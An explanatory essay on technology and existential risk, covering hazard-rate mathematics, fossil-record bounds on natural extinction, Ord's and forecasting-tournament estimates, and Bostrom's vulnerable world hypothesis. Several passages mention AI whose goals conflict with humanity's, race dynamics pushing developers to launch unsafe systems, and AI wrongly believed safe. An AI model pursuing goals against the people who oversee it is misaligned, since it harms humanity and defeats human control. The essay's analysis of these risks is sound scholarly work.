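# Does technology increase existential risk? Weapons, ecological damage, AI and the case for global governance

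## What does it mean for technology to increase existential risk?

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. For most of history the plausible causes were natural, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. Since the mid-twentieth century, scientists and philosophers have argued that technology has added human-made causes: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, severe ecological damage and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many also argue that existing governments cannot control these dangers. A reader can accept that technology increases existential risk without accepting that governments cannot control the dangers, and vice versa.

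The worry began with physicists. After 1945 many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb favoured international control of atomic energy, but according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), they had little influence because they no longer controlled nuclear policy. In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and the other signatories wrote as members of a species "whose continued existence is in doubt". In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of the effects of nuclear war, and he later popularised the idea of a "time of perils", a dangerous period that humanity might survive. The computer scientist Bill Joy, in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), shifted attention from the arsenals of states to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. These fields need no large facilities or rare materials, and Joy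 feared that individuals or small groups could use them for "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Bostrom defined existential risk as a subject of its own in a 2002 essay. The astronomer Martin Rees discussed the new technologies in a 2003 book, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) brought existential risk to a wide readership.

### Extinction, catastrophe and devastation

Human extinction differs in kind from a very large number of deaths. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) attributes the survival of the species to the fact that people normally die at different times while others are born. In an extinction, everyone dies and no one is born to replace them. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he considered the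 difference between the two wars much greater because the survivors' descendants might have a billion years of history ahead of them.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, starts from the same idea but defines existential risk more broadly, to include both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. A global catastrophe, by contrast, does serious damage worldwide but leaves recovery possible. Bostrom's 2002 essay, *Existential Risks*, had already distinguished "endurable" global risks from "terminal" ones.

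In his 2019 paper, Bostrom set a lower threshold, "civilisational devastation", which he defined as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He chose it because he thought even people who distrust surveillance or world government might accept drastic measures to prevent a disaster of this size, though it falls well short of extinction.

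A disaster can be a global catastrophe and an instance of civilisational devastation without being existential. Suppose that a war kills half of humanity. About four billion people die, more than three times the number required by Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation. About four billion survive, roughly the world population of the mid-1970s. If they and their descendants rebuild, the war was not an existential catastrophe.

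Suppose one regime takes control of the whole world and uses surveillance to make its overthrow impossible. It might kill comparatively few people and keep industry running. But if it lasts forever and most future people live badly under it, humanity has lost its prospects without going extinct. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) counts such a takeover among the cases that a definition of the term should cover. She also includes a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, and climate change that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

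The requirement of permanence makes the definition hard to apply. As Greaves points out, people living just after a worldwide takeover could not know whether it would last. If it collapsed after forty years, it would never have been an existential catastrophe. The wider definition also rests on a judgement about which futures are worth having, as Bostrom accepts. Two people who give different probabilities of "existential catastrophe" may therefore disagree about values rather than danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a single probability of extinction is informative only when its endpoint, assumptions and time horizon are clear.

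### Risk per year and risk over all time

The hazard rate supplies the time horizon. It is the probability of an existential catastrophe per unit of time, usually per year, given survival until then. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use it to calculate the chance of surviving over any period. If the hazard rate is 0.1% a year, humanity gets through one year with probability 0.999, through two years with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and so on. If the rate changes over time, each year contributes a different factor. In continuous time the product of all these factors becomes

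S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds)

where δ(s) is the hazard rate at time s and S(t) is the probability of survival to time t. The integral is the area under a graph of the hazard rate. Extended over all future time, that area is the cumulative risk.

With a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, the area under the hazard curve after a century is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, and exp(−0.1) gives a survival probability of about 90%. After a thousand years the area is 1 and the probability falls to 37%. After ten thousand years it is below one in 20,000. The *Stern Review*, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, used 0.1% as the annual probability of extinction when it discounted future benefits, but this rate was an assumption and had not been measured.

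Cumulative risk can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. When it is small, it nearly equals the probability of catastrophe. A cumulative risk of 0.1, for example, means a 9.5% chance. The difference grows as cumulative risk rises. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which applies hazard rates to AI, equates a 75% chance of catastrophe with a cumulative risk of about 1.39.

With any constant hazard rate, however low, the area under the curve grows without limit and the chance of surviving for ever is zero. Long-run survival has a positive probability only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep the total area finite. A decline in proportion to 1/t is too slow, but a decline in proportion to 1/t² is fast enough.

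### Three claims in one sentence

"Technology increases existential risk" can mean any of the following:

- Technology creates new ways to perish.
- Technology raises the hazard rate, the risk in each year.
- Technology raises the probability that an existential catastrophe ever happens.

Technology has created new ways for humanity to perish, such as nuclear war, which was impossible in 1900. But the knowledge that creates dangers also removes some. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a society that can engineer pathogens but may also be able to detect new diseases, develop vaccines and organise quarantines. The hazard rate depends on the balance of all these abilities, so the risk per year can fall even as the number of dangers grows.

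A higher risk per year does not determine whether catastrophe ever happens. Two hypothetical futures illustrate this. In the flat one, humanity stays at a single level of technology and faces a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every year forever. In the humped one, new technologies raise the annual risk to 0.5% for a century, after which better protection and institutions reduce it to zero.

| Chance of surviving | Flat: 0.1% a year for ever | Humped: 0.5% a year for 100 years, then zero |
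|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% | 61% |
| 500 years | 61% | 61% |
| 1,000 years | 37% | 61% |
| 10,000 years | under 0.01% | 61% |
| All future time | 0% | 61% |

Each year of the dangerous century carries five times the risk of a year in the flat future, and people alive then would be right to complain. But the chance that catastrophe ever happens is 39% in the humped future and 100% in the flat one.

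This result depends heavily on the hazard falling to zero. If the hazard stayed at 0.5% a year, eventual catastrophe would be certain in both futures. Technology would only shorten the average wait from 1,000 years to 200, which would still be a serious loss.

The choice of comparison matters as much. If the flat future also became safe after its first century, its chance of lasting survival would be 90%, and the new technologies would have raised the risk in every sense. In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) base their models of growth and risk on the premise that stagnation is not perfectly safe once any risky technology exists. Someone who compares the present with a world that never had such technology is asking a different question, and will probably get an answer less favourable to technology.

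### State risk and transition risk

How speed affects these curves depends on how a danger arises. State risk comes from remaining at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals are an example, because each year we live with them brings another chance of war by accident or decision. Transition risk, which some writers call step risk, comes from developing or introducing something new. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and gives asteroid impacts as a typical state risk and AI as perhaps the clearest transition risk.

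If the hazard is constant, spending twice as long at one level of technology adds twice as much state risk. Transition risk, however, can be the same no matter how long the transition takes. Suppose that progress requires ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance of getting through all ten is about 90%, whether society runs them within a decade or over a century. Society can lower the risk only by skipping some experiments or making them safer, so a delay helps only if people use the time to do so.

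One technology can carry both state risk and transition risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models AI this way, with state risk for the time spent at each level of capability and transition risk for each gain in capability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* explains that a pause in development removes the transition risk while it lasts, but the state risk from existing systems keeps accumulating. The relative size of the two risks is largely guesswork. The scenario in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* splits the cumulative hazard evenly between them and takes its total, a 75% chance of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

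### Two meanings of "hard to govern"

Whether the hazard rate falls depends partly on whether anyone has both the motive and the power to reduce it. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it. A laboratory that skips a containment step saves money, but if a pathogen escapes, other people bear most of the harm. In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead. Two states may both prefer a world without an arms race and still both build weapons, because neither can rely on the other to stop.

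Safety from existential risk is what economists call a public good, because nobody can exclude others from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. A country that receives a twentieth of the benefit gains $5 billion, so it will not pay for the programme alone, and it may hope that others will. The people with most to gain are not yet born and cannot contribute. Bostrom argues that even a world state might therefore capture only a small fraction of the benefits and spend too little.

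The prospect of extinction may also weaken the motive to prevent it. In the model of *The Paradox of Doom*, extinction risk always makes people more impatient, since it is better to consume before the disaster comes. Competition between firms can also weaken the motive for safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies the race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It finds that the danger depends on market structure, resource constraints and institutions as well as technical factors, because these shape the balance between speed and safety.

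People who call such dangers "hard to govern" often mean that states and firms pursue their own interests and nobody has the authority to bind them all. Bostrom describes the present order as a "semi-anarchic default condition", with limited preventive policing, limited global governance and many actors with diverse motives. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world moves far enough out of that condition.

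Others mean that no central authority could manage the risk, however much power it had. It would have to recognise dangerous research before any disaster revealed the danger, find small or hidden projects, and act before the technology changed again. An existential catastrophe would leave no chance to learn from failure, and Bostrom himself doubts that many institutions can consistently show the foresight this requires.

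The two difficulties are easier to tell apart if we imagine that every state handed its powers to a single world government. That government could impose a carbon tax that no country had been willing to adopt alone, so the obstacle there was the lack of a global authority. But if someone could make a lethal pathogen in a spare room with ordinary equipment, the government would need the means to detect it as well as the legal authority to act. Bostrom accepts that monitoring the whole population could, without adequate safeguards, lead to a permanent tyranny.

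## Is humanity in more danger now than before modern technology?

To answer this, we need to compare the risk of extinction from natural causes with the risk that technology has added. The fossil record limits how high our estimates of the natural risk can plausibly be, but we have almost no track record for the added risk, so people estimate it largely by judgement.

Recent estimates vary widely. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* listed 17 threats to health this century. According to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, the commission found that nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI carry a risk of extinction, though the forecasters it worked with showed "wide divergence" over AI. In an editorial quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the journal judged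 that the likelihood of both dangers "remains low".

An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the mean forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, in March 2026 was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about three percentage points. In a September 2026 interview reported in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

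### How past survival limits the natural risk

Researchers cannot estimate the natural risk of human extinction by counting past cases, because there are none, and any list of natural hazards might omit an unknown one. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided both problems by using the length of time humanity has already survived. They assumed a constant annual extinction rate, μ, which makes the probability of surviving t years e^(−μt). They then looked for the rate at which surviving this long would be one-tenth as likely as if the risk were close to zero.

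The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, which gives:

e^(−2,000,000 μ) = 0.1, so μ ≈ 2.3 / 2,000,000, or about 1 in 870,000 a year

Over a century, this comes to about 1 in 8,700, or just over 0.01%. This is an upper bound, and the true rate may be much lower. The factor of one tenth is a relative likelihood, not a 90% confidence level. It measures how well a given rate fits the record, so someone with strong independent reasons to expect a higher rate could still do so.

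The bound is looser with a shorter track record or a stricter standard for ruling rates out:

| Track record | Annual bound, relative likelihood 1 in 10 | Annual bound, relative likelihood 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (early fossils of modern humans) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (older fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

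The well-known extinction risk figure of 1 in 870,000 a year depends on counting the whole genus *Homo* as having survived, although several of its species, including *Homo erectus*, died out. Counting only our own species gives a figure of 1 in 87,000 a year, or about 1 in 870 a century.

### Does survival bias the evidence?

No one could observe a past in which humanity died out. Even if most species like ours perished early, the survivors would find no extinction in their own history and might conclude that they had never been in much danger. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap in the evidence the "anthropic shadow".

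To test for the effect, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added another random event to their model, the arrival of people able to study their own past. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science typically took a million years to develop, very few populations would survive long enough to develop science, and those that did would take only about 1,000 years on average. Their record of survival would be much shorter than ours, which is at least 200,000 years long. In this model, correcting for the effect changes the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to develop.

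The result changes if science cannot arise early. If science always took 200,000 years to develop, every observer would find at least 200,000 years of past survival whatever the risk, so the record could not be used to estimate it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed timetable is implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

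They also checked the bounds against evidence that depends less on our survival. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. That fits the bounds for our species but lies above the strictest bound for the genus. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal because we are numerous, widespread and able to eat many foods. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once in six million years, a rate well within every bound. Very large volcanic eruptions are more frequent, perhaps one every 17,000 years, but there is little evidence that any of them nearly wiped us out. People in South Africa thrived before and after the Toba eruption 74,000 years ago, the most severe of the past two million years.

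Some critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), deny that the anthropic shadow biases estimates from the historical record at all. For example, a man who has survived 50 rounds of Russian roulette could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the gun was empty, because his survival is far more likely if it was. If the same reasoning holds for humanity, the bounds in the table need no correction.

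### Old hazards in a modern civilisation

The bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, objects that past survival is weak evidence of how natural hazards would affect a fragile, interconnected civilisation (summarised in ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025, *Extinction of the human species*). Foragers lived in scattered groups and found their own food. Most people now depend on distant farms, power grids and trade, so a volcanic eruption that foragers could have survived might cause famine in a city.

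Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern travel could spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and that a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. But they point out that for a natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the natural risk at least 14 times under the loosest bound, and 870 times under the strictest.

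Baum's objection makes the bounds less reliable as estimates of what an eruption or epidemic might do today. It does not show that humanity is as safe as it used to be, since modern life created the fragility. A collapse of civilisation would also not necessarily lead to extinction, because survivors might recover.

### Estimates of the human-made risk

The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-author of the natural bound, gave the best-known set of estimates in *The Precipice*. They cover existential catastrophe over the hundred years from 2020:

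| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| All natural causes except pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
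| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. His total covers a period ending slightly after 2100 and includes catastrophes that humanity survives but never recovers from, although writers often quote it as the chance of extinction by 2100. Most of the total comes from technologies that were still developing when he wrote. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together contribute only about 3 in 1,000.

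The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament sampled opinion more broadly. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast the dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources. Some were experts in relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They discussed their reasons, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a fall in population below 5,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*.

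The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for 2100:

| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The groups disagreed most about AI. AI experts put the chance that it would cause extinction at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Superforecasters also considered extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen, whereas Ord considered an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics about 33 times as likely as one from nuclear war.

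### Comparing the two risks

Ord's total of 1 in 6 a century is about 1,450 times the strictest natural bound of 1 in 8,700. The ratio depends on both the estimate and the bound:

| Estimate of total risk | Against 1 in 870,000 a year | Against 1 in 87,000 a year | Against 1 in 14,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 1 in 6 over 100 years | 1,450 times | 145 times | 23 times |
| Tournament experts, 6% by 2100 | 670 times | 67 times | 11 times |
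| Superforecasters, 1% by 2100 | 110 times | 11 times | 2 times |

Even the superforecasters' estimate exceeds the loosest bound, though not by much. Ord's ratios are somewhat too high because his total includes outcomes other than extinction. But if the true natural risk is far below the bounds, every ratio in the table is too low.

Technology also reduces natural risks, from asteroids as well as disease. Asteroids more than one kilometre across strike about once in 500,000 years, or a 1 in 5,000 chance in an average century. Astronomers have now traced the paths of 95% of them, and Ord puts the chance of such an impact in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. This estimate is lower because surveys have shown that the known asteroids are not on course to hit us. If one were, the surveys would give us time to try to deflect it.

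But these gains can offset only a small amount of new danger. If natural causes have at most a 1 in 8,700 chance of driving humanity extinct each century, removing all of them would reduce the risk by no more than that. A single new danger with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each century would outweigh that reduction.

Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed the risks from AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a report by the American research organisation RAND that Congress required by law. They concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising in recent years and would probably rise over the next decade. They expected the risk from asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes to stay constant or fall, and the other risks to grow because of human activities. They could not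 determine the size of the change in AI risk with any confidence.

The RAND assessment supports the view that human activity now drives the change in risk, but it does not confirm Ord's numbers. It mainly concerns global catastrophe rather than existential risk, and it gives likelihoods only where estimating them seemed feasible. Even for nuclear war, the estimates it reports for this century range from negligible to more than 80%.

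### How much are the estimates worth?

We have no base rate for human-made extinction, meaning a record of how often it has happened in comparable cases. We can also learn little from our recent survival, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' method shows. Under the same calculation, two million years of survival puts the upper limit on the annual chance of extinction at 1 in 870,000, but the 81 years we have lived with nuclear weapons put it at only 1 in 35. That would allow a 94% chance of extinction over a century, which is too high a limit to be useful because we can rule out much lower risks without a model.

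Humanity would probably have survived since 1945 under both Ord's estimate and the superforecasters', so our survival does not settle their disagreement either. If Ord's risk of 1 in 6 a century had applied throughout, the chance of lasting these 81 years would have been about 86%. At the superforecasters' rate, it would have been about 99%.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 as an example. President Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 ended in extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the loosest bound on natural risk. So the risk from nuclear war could exceed the natural risk even if such a war were very unlikely to cause extinction. But the 1 in 3,000 estimate depends on the figure of one in 1,000, which is an assumption.

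Debate has not made the estimates converge. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side in the tournament materially changed the other's views in four months, despite payments for persuasion. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, so the estimates may reflect a general outlook as much as knowledge of each danger.

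Accuracy on short-term questions has not shown whose estimates of existential risk to trust. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that accuracy was almost uncorrelated with views on existential risk. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters' low estimates of existential risk from AI, although predicting extinction is a different task from predicting test scores.

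The answers also depend on who is asked and how the questions are worded. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives existential risk a high priority. In a separate survey of the public, answers were about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, but nobody had tested them for it.

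Surveys about AI have similar problems. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event a similar question and found a mean of 50.5%. That figure was higher partly because people interested in the danger had chosen to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI language models the question from the 2023 survey, and 90% of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models had learned from much of the same human writing, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

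The philosopher David Thorstad goes further in his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, arguing that many prominent estimates are inflated or supported by too little evidence and argument. This criticism matters for engineered pandemics, which Ord gives a 1 in 30 chance of causing existential catastrophe this century. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts this estimate with an earlier paper in which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered human extinction from an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely but did not rule it out.

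Thorstad's criticism is a good reason not to treat 1 in 6 as a measurement, or to rely on the ratio of 1,450. It is weaker evidence that the danger has not grown at all. If Ord's total were 100 times too high, the remaining risk would be 1 in 600 a century, still about 14 times the strictest bound on natural risk. If it were 200 times too high, the remaining risk would be 1 in 1,200, which is below the looser bound of 1 in 870, and the fossil record alone could not show which risk was greater.

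## Why might some technologies be too dangerous for the present world order?

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns what would happen if someone invented a technology that present-day police forces and treaties could not contain. It does not depend on any estimate of existential risk. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We cannot put a ball back once we have drawn it, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Humanity has drawn many balls without finding a black one, and Bostrom thinks this was luck, since nobody was being especially careful.

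According to EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bertrand Russell arguably expressed an early version of the worry that some technologies are too dangerous for the present world order in 1945, when he spoke to the House of Lords about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### The "easy nukes" thought experiment

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make one.

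In this imagined history, Szilard wants to keep his discovery secret. But he cannot persuade other physicists to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Even if he convinced the American government to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, dismissed researchers would try to guess the reason, and some would succeed. Staff would leak the secret, and scientists abroad would discover it for themselves.

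The government could instead try to remove the materials by banning glass-making and seizing batteries, but people would hide some, and no modern society can do without metal. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, under constant surveillance, and the authorities execute anyone who has banned materials. In the pessimistic ending, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can still build a bomb. If the survivors ever rebuilt their industry, they would regain the means to make one.

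None of this could happen with real nuclear weapons, because they are hard to make. That difficulty is a fact of physics that nobody chose, and Szilard could not have known about it when he had his idea.

### What the hypothesis claims

On Bostrom's hypothesis, continued technological development eventually makes devastation extremely likely if the world stays in the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features:

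- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** States have no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
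- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest. A few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Even if the hypothesis is true, humanity is not necessarily doomed. The world might leave the default condition in time, or someone might develop an affordable defence that ends a period of vulnerability. Bostrom calls it "an open question" whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

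Bostrom's hypothesis concerns only the devastation of civilisation, so it is weaker than a claim about extinction. He mentions a separate version about existential catastrophe, but evidence for the weaker version does not establish the stronger one.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by how the devastation comes about. His main examples are imaginary or very unlikely, but most have a real counterpart:

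| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example | Closest real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Engineered pandemics |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction, or to risk it | A safe nuclear first strike | Nuclear war, a race to build AI |
| Type-2b | A great many actors each gain from doing a little harm | Much worse global warming | Climate change |
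| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its users overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | AI that everyone wrongly believes is safe |

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Such attacks are hard to prevent because the police must stop every one, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. One country with weak controls can also endanger all the others.

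Type-2a vulnerabilities can lead to catastrophe even when no one has unusual motives. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because submarines carrying nuclear missiles were hard to find. This gave both sides a reason not to strike first. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Whoever attacked first might then have escaped almost unharmed, and each side's fear of the other could have started a war. Better policing at home would not have helped, because the attack would have come from the states themselves.

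This example is less remote than easy nukes. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that the Americans could at one time identify and locate individual Soviet submarines. He also cites 2017 research on how better sensors, drones and AI threaten deterrence. But experts disagree about how dangerous the real Cold War was. Bostrom cites one estimate that the chance of avoiding a nuclear war between the superpowers was below 50%, while the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability of nuclear war has always been very low.

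Climate change resembles a Type-2b vulnerability, in which no single actor can do much damage. To make it a clear threat to civilisation, Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that temperatures rise by 15°C or 20°C instead of about 3°C. He also imagines an action that saves each person a small fraction of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world's population does it. He suspects that half of us might do it for a saving of less than 1%, since most people give so little to global charities. Governments can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few cheats, so they do not need to watch everyone. Getting enough countries to agree is harder, but they have sometimes managed it, as with the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

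Bostrom illustrates Type-0 with the history of nuclear testing. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, proved them right. But in 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. If Teller's colleagues had made a similar mistake, and the atmosphere really could have ignited, the 1945 test would have ended life on Earth.

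Bostrom counts a disaster as Type-0 only if the people responsible would have gone ahead even without rivalry, because they wrongly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms. If the American scientists had known of a 1% risk and accepted it for fear of a German bomb, the vulnerability would have been Type-2a. Bostrom also describes an AI race in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose its lead to someone more reckless. This is a Type-2a vulnerability, and an enforceable agreement could in principle prevent it. If everyone agreed to launch a system that they wrongly believed was safe, the vulnerability would be Type-0, and a world government could make the same mistake.

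### The arithmetic of the apocalyptic residual

How many capable people would make a Type-1 disaster likely? Suppose that n people are able to devastate civilisation and that each has a probability f of doing so. The chance that none of them acts is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times, so the probability that at least one acts is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred. The middle column below uses one in a million and assumes every attempt succeeds. The last column assumes only one attempt in 100 succeeds.

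| Capable people | Chance of devastation if every attempt succeeds | If one attempt in 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 9.5% |

With a million capable people, the expected number of attackers is exactly one, but there is still a 37% chance that nobody attacks.

The figures in the middle column assume that a single success is enough, that every attempt works, and that capable people are as likely to act as anyone else. They also assume that people decide independently. But one attack might inspire others, as Bostrom expects after the first "easy" nuclear bombing, or a shared cause, such as a war or an extremist movement, might lead many people to act at once. Attacks would then cluster, with long quiet periods between them, so for the same average number of attackers, the chance of at least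 one attack would be lower than the formula gives.

The formula has no time period. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos adds one by making f an annual probability, so the chance of surviving y years is (1 − f)ⁿʸ. In his example, 10,000 capable people each have a one in ten million chance of acting in any year, and the cumulative risk reaches 1% after about ten years and 50% after about 700.

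To see how many people might become able to end civilisation, Sotos counted the names on scientific papers about genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. About 180,000 names appeared on five or more papers. If all these people had that ability, the time until the risk of civilisation ending reached 50% would fall from about 700 years to 39. But no known genetic technique can end civilisation, and Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms. His count shows how many people might quickly learn such a technique if someone discovered it.

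The number of capable people could also grow. In an unfinished draft, *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) explore what happens if that number doubles every two years as equipment becomes cheaper. At that rate, the 700 years in Sotos's example would shrink to about 16, and making each person ten times less likely to act would add less than seven years. However, two years is roughly how long computing power has taken to double, which is a weak guide to how fast laboratory skill spreads.

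### Why Bostrom looks to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks the first two would help in some cases but could not protect civilisation in general.

Halting all technological development would mean ending invention almost everywhere, which Bostrom considers unrealistic. He would also count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. But he supports giving up particular lines of research, such as laser enrichment of uranium, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but could also make bomb material easier to produce. Delaying dangerous technologies until defences are ready can also help, unless attack has a permanent advantage over defence.

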